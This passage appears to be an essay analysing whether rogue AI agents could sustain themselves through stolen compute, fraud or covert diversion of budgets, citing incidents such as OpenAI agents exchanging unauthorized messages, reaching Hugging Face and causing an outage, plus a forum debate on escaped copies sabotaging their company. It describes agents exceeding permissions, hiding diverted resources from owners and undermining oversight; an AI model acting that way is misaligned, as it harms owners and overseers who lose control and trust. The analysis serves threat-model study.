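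OpenAI traces the first unauthorized message between agents to May 12. One of its teams saw some of the activity in late May, but the company did not start to shut it down until July 19, apart from a brief interruption earlier that month. OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of such tests. Staff must pause the work after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

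The clearest case of stolen AI services involved human attackers. METR (2026) reports that in March, attackers stole access to its account with an AI developer and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. That money would rent roughly 400 H100s for the same period, though the compute they used cost less because the price of AI services includes the developer's markup. The developer bore the cost because it had given METR the credits for free.

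METR did not notice at first because its own research uses AI models heavily, and because it was not paying for the credits and so had no natural spending limit. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes about $82,000 of unauthorized use in roughly two days on the account of a small company in Mexico that normally spent $180 a month. The company's daily bill was higher than METR's, but its episode ended much sooner.

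The difference in duration greatly affects how many processors a thief can hold at once. The table assumes the thief gains 100 processors a week, each worth $2 an hour.

| Average time a thief holds a processor | Processors held | Value per week |
|---|---|---|
| Five weeks | 500 | $168,000 |
| Three weeks, as at METR | 300 | $100,800 |
| Two days, as in Mexico | 29 | $9,600 |
| One hour | 0.6 | $200 |

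Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that several large American banks had detected agents in customers' accounts without the banks' authorization. The customers had generally given the agents their passwords, which most banks forbid. But people familiar with the matter told Mills that some agents had contacted call centers or appeared to act without instructions from the user.

The word "appeared" matters because many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions. An agent that seems to act on its own may only have misread a request. Morgan Stanley told Mills that it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms, and Mills mentions no stolen money. Mills told CBS News in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that "a lot of cases" would involve customers who had shared their passwords. Most banks now allow, or plan to allow, agents to read account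 data but not move money.

These cases show that human thieves can take valuable compute, that agents can divert it, and that an owner may take weeks to notice either. None shows an agent supporting itself by theft.

### Is crime a better market than work?

Ball suspects that self-funding agents will turn to crime because crime sometimes has high margins. Part of a human criminal's margin compensates for the risk of prison. An agent cannot go to prison, so it might commit fraud for a much smaller margin. The first agents could earn a lot, but other agents with the same weights would have the same advantage over human criminals, and competition among them would reduce the margin.

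Fraud is also becoming easier for people to commit. In Axios' *AI's threat to your money* (2026), Laura Spiekerman, cofounder of the fraud-prevention company Alloy, says AI makes fraud "so convincing and so cheap to pull off". In a separate case in May 2026, people who seemed to want money and relied heavily on AI agents attacked METR, which found no evidence that they had obtained private data. An agent acting for itself would therefore have to compete with human criminals who own computers and bank accounts and use similar models.

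Agents that steal would compete for a limited number of victims. Suppose 1,000 agents steal a total of $2 million a week. Each takes $2,000 and pays about $496 for compute, and that large margin attracts more agents. If the total stays at $2 million, the margin disappears at about 4,000 agents. New sellers of lawful work can attract new buyers by lowering prices, but thieves can't expand their market that way.

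The amount lost to fraud sets a rough limit on how many agents fraud could support. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, American consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, a quarter more than the year before, while the FBI put total losses above $16.6 billion. That $16.6 billion equals 13 days of Nvidia's revenue, and if agents stole all of it and had no other expenses, they could rent about 640,000 H100s for a year at the late-November price.

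The real limit could be higher, because many victims never report their losses and the figures cover only the United States. AI may also make new kinds of theft possible. But agents would not capture the whole market, and laundering, concealment and identity fees would use up part of what they took.

An agent on hijacked compute still faces this competition. It pays no rent, but it could rent the processor to someone else, so crime is worthwhile only if it brings in more than renting the processor out would. Rival thieves would also compete for processors to hijack, putting more effort into each one until hijacking it cost almost as much as it could earn.

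An agent can keep earning a margin if it knows of a weakness that nobody else has found, much as a lawful agent might by keeping a better production method secret. The difference is that the victims are also looking for the weakness, and once they repair it, nobody can profit from it.

Defenders can use AI too, and they usually have more money. But several experts told Axios that fraudsters were already ahead of the banks. One of Mills's sources doubted that money alone would solve the problem, because AI is developing so quickly. Banks are planning how to secure accounts and restore customers' access after a successful attack.

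The balance may differ by target. A bank that can reverse a payment has time to discover a fraud, but the owner of a hijacked processor cannot recover the hours a thief has already used. Crime probably offers better margins than lawful work where few agents have arrived and defenses are weak. If the profits are large, more agents will likely arrive and defenses improve, though victims could lose a great deal first.

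### Control without title

An agent can benefit from an asset without taking it from its owner. Suppose a company lets an agent manage a purchasing budget of $10 million a year, and the agent spends 1% of it on its own purposes. That is $100,000 a year, about as much as four H100s earn in rent. The company still legally owns the budget, and its accounts show only slightly high prices.

Economists use the term "agency problem" for the gap between what an owner wants and what a manager does. The problem is much older than AI, and a human manager who hires relatives or favors a friend's firm causes the same kind of loss. Title establishes who is entitled to the benefit of an asset, but the owner has to examine how the manager uses the asset to find out who actually benefits.

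Competition normally limits such losses. If agents at one insurer divert $1 for every hour they work, the insurer's cost per agent-hour rises from $2.95 to $3.95. A rival whose agents divert nothing can charge less and win the first insurer's customers.

This protection fails if every available agent diverts the same amount. All insurers then have costs of $3.95, and no low-cost rival reveals the problem. If x is the amount diverted per agent-hour, the market price becomes

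w_A = k · r_c + x

The x works like a licence fee, except that the agents, not a developer, decide how to use it. They would collect a surplus from ordinary work without owning anything, an outcome that the argument about competing copies rules out. Owners would keep using the agents because a human handler costs $20.

A price-fixing agreement between agents would fail if one of them charged less. Diversion is harder to undercut because the insurers set the price and do not know about the diversion. It could still fail if one developer offered an honest model, or if an insurer compared its agents' results with those of an older model or a human auditor. Diversion also requires many copies to divert money in similar ways without an owner noticing. Copies of one model might do so because they share the same tendencies, but agents from different developers would be less likely to.

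At OpenAI, agents with different tasks began to pursue common aims, and the company took more than two months to stop them. But the incident also shows that control without legal ownership is limited. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests and restricted access to the model's weights. The agents had no legal claim to the processors and no other compute to move to.

### Does counting processors mislead?

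At $2 an hour each, 500 hijacked processors would earn at most $8.7 million a year. By Huang's estimate, a company with a gigawatt of AI infrastructure can take in $40 billion, about 4,600 times as much. Lawful companies can run equally capable models, buy the newest chips, borrow money and sign contracts. On these figures, rogue agents could hardly compete with them, even if nobody managed to shut all the agents down. The agents might survive for years in small groups and still have a tiny share of the world's compute.

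In a reply to Xu and Shulman, Donald Hobson objected that this reasoning treats each side as having a definite quantity of resources. It also assumes that an agent can gain resources only slowly, by reinvesting, and that the richer side can survive any sabotage by the poorer one. Hobson called the assumption "blatantly untrue", because money or equipment that one party nominally controls can end up benefiting another.

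Daniel Kokotajlo agreed. In Xu and Shulman's example, the company, Alpha, has far more money and processors than the escaped copy of its AI, Alice, but it also runs copies of Alice on those processors. Kokotajlo argued that these copies might refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine Alpha's plans, and that perhaps no amount of money could make them work fully for Alpha. Having more processors would then give Alpha less of an advantage.

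If lawful companies have a million processors and agents divert 1% of the work done on them, the agents control as much computing as 10,000 processors provide. That is 20 times the stolen stock of 500, which agents could match by diverting 0.05%. Counting only stolen processors could therefore badly underestimate the agents' resources.

By the same calculation, even if agents diverted 1% of the processors' work, the other 99% would still serve the owners. Agents would need to divert about half to have the use of as much compute as the owners. Long before then, companies would probably notice that they were getting much less work for their money, unless the agents could also hide the shortfall.

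Hobson and Kokotajlo could reply that an agent may not need equal resources. Kokotajlo points to Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who all conquered much larger populations with small forces within a generation. He treats them as a natural experiment in what a few people with certain advantages can do against many. But Cortés and Pizarro also had local allies, and epidemics weakened their enemies. Kokotajlo also chose cases in which the small force won, so they show that such victories are possible, but not how often they happen.

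Another commenter, ryan_b, agreed that comparing totals is misleading but wanted a better explanation of why. Totals hide differences between kinds of resources, and they describe a fixed situation even though both sides can act. ryan_b still found Xu and Shulman's estimate of the value of weights useful and did not think resources were irrelevant.

The number of processors an agent controls predicts how much work it can sell better than how much disruption it can cause. An agent needs about as much compute as a large company to sell as much work, whether it buys, steals or diverts that compute, but it may need very little to disrupt the company. In early July, agents at OpenAI overloaded a shared internal service using only OpenAI's own compute, causing an outage that lasted several days.
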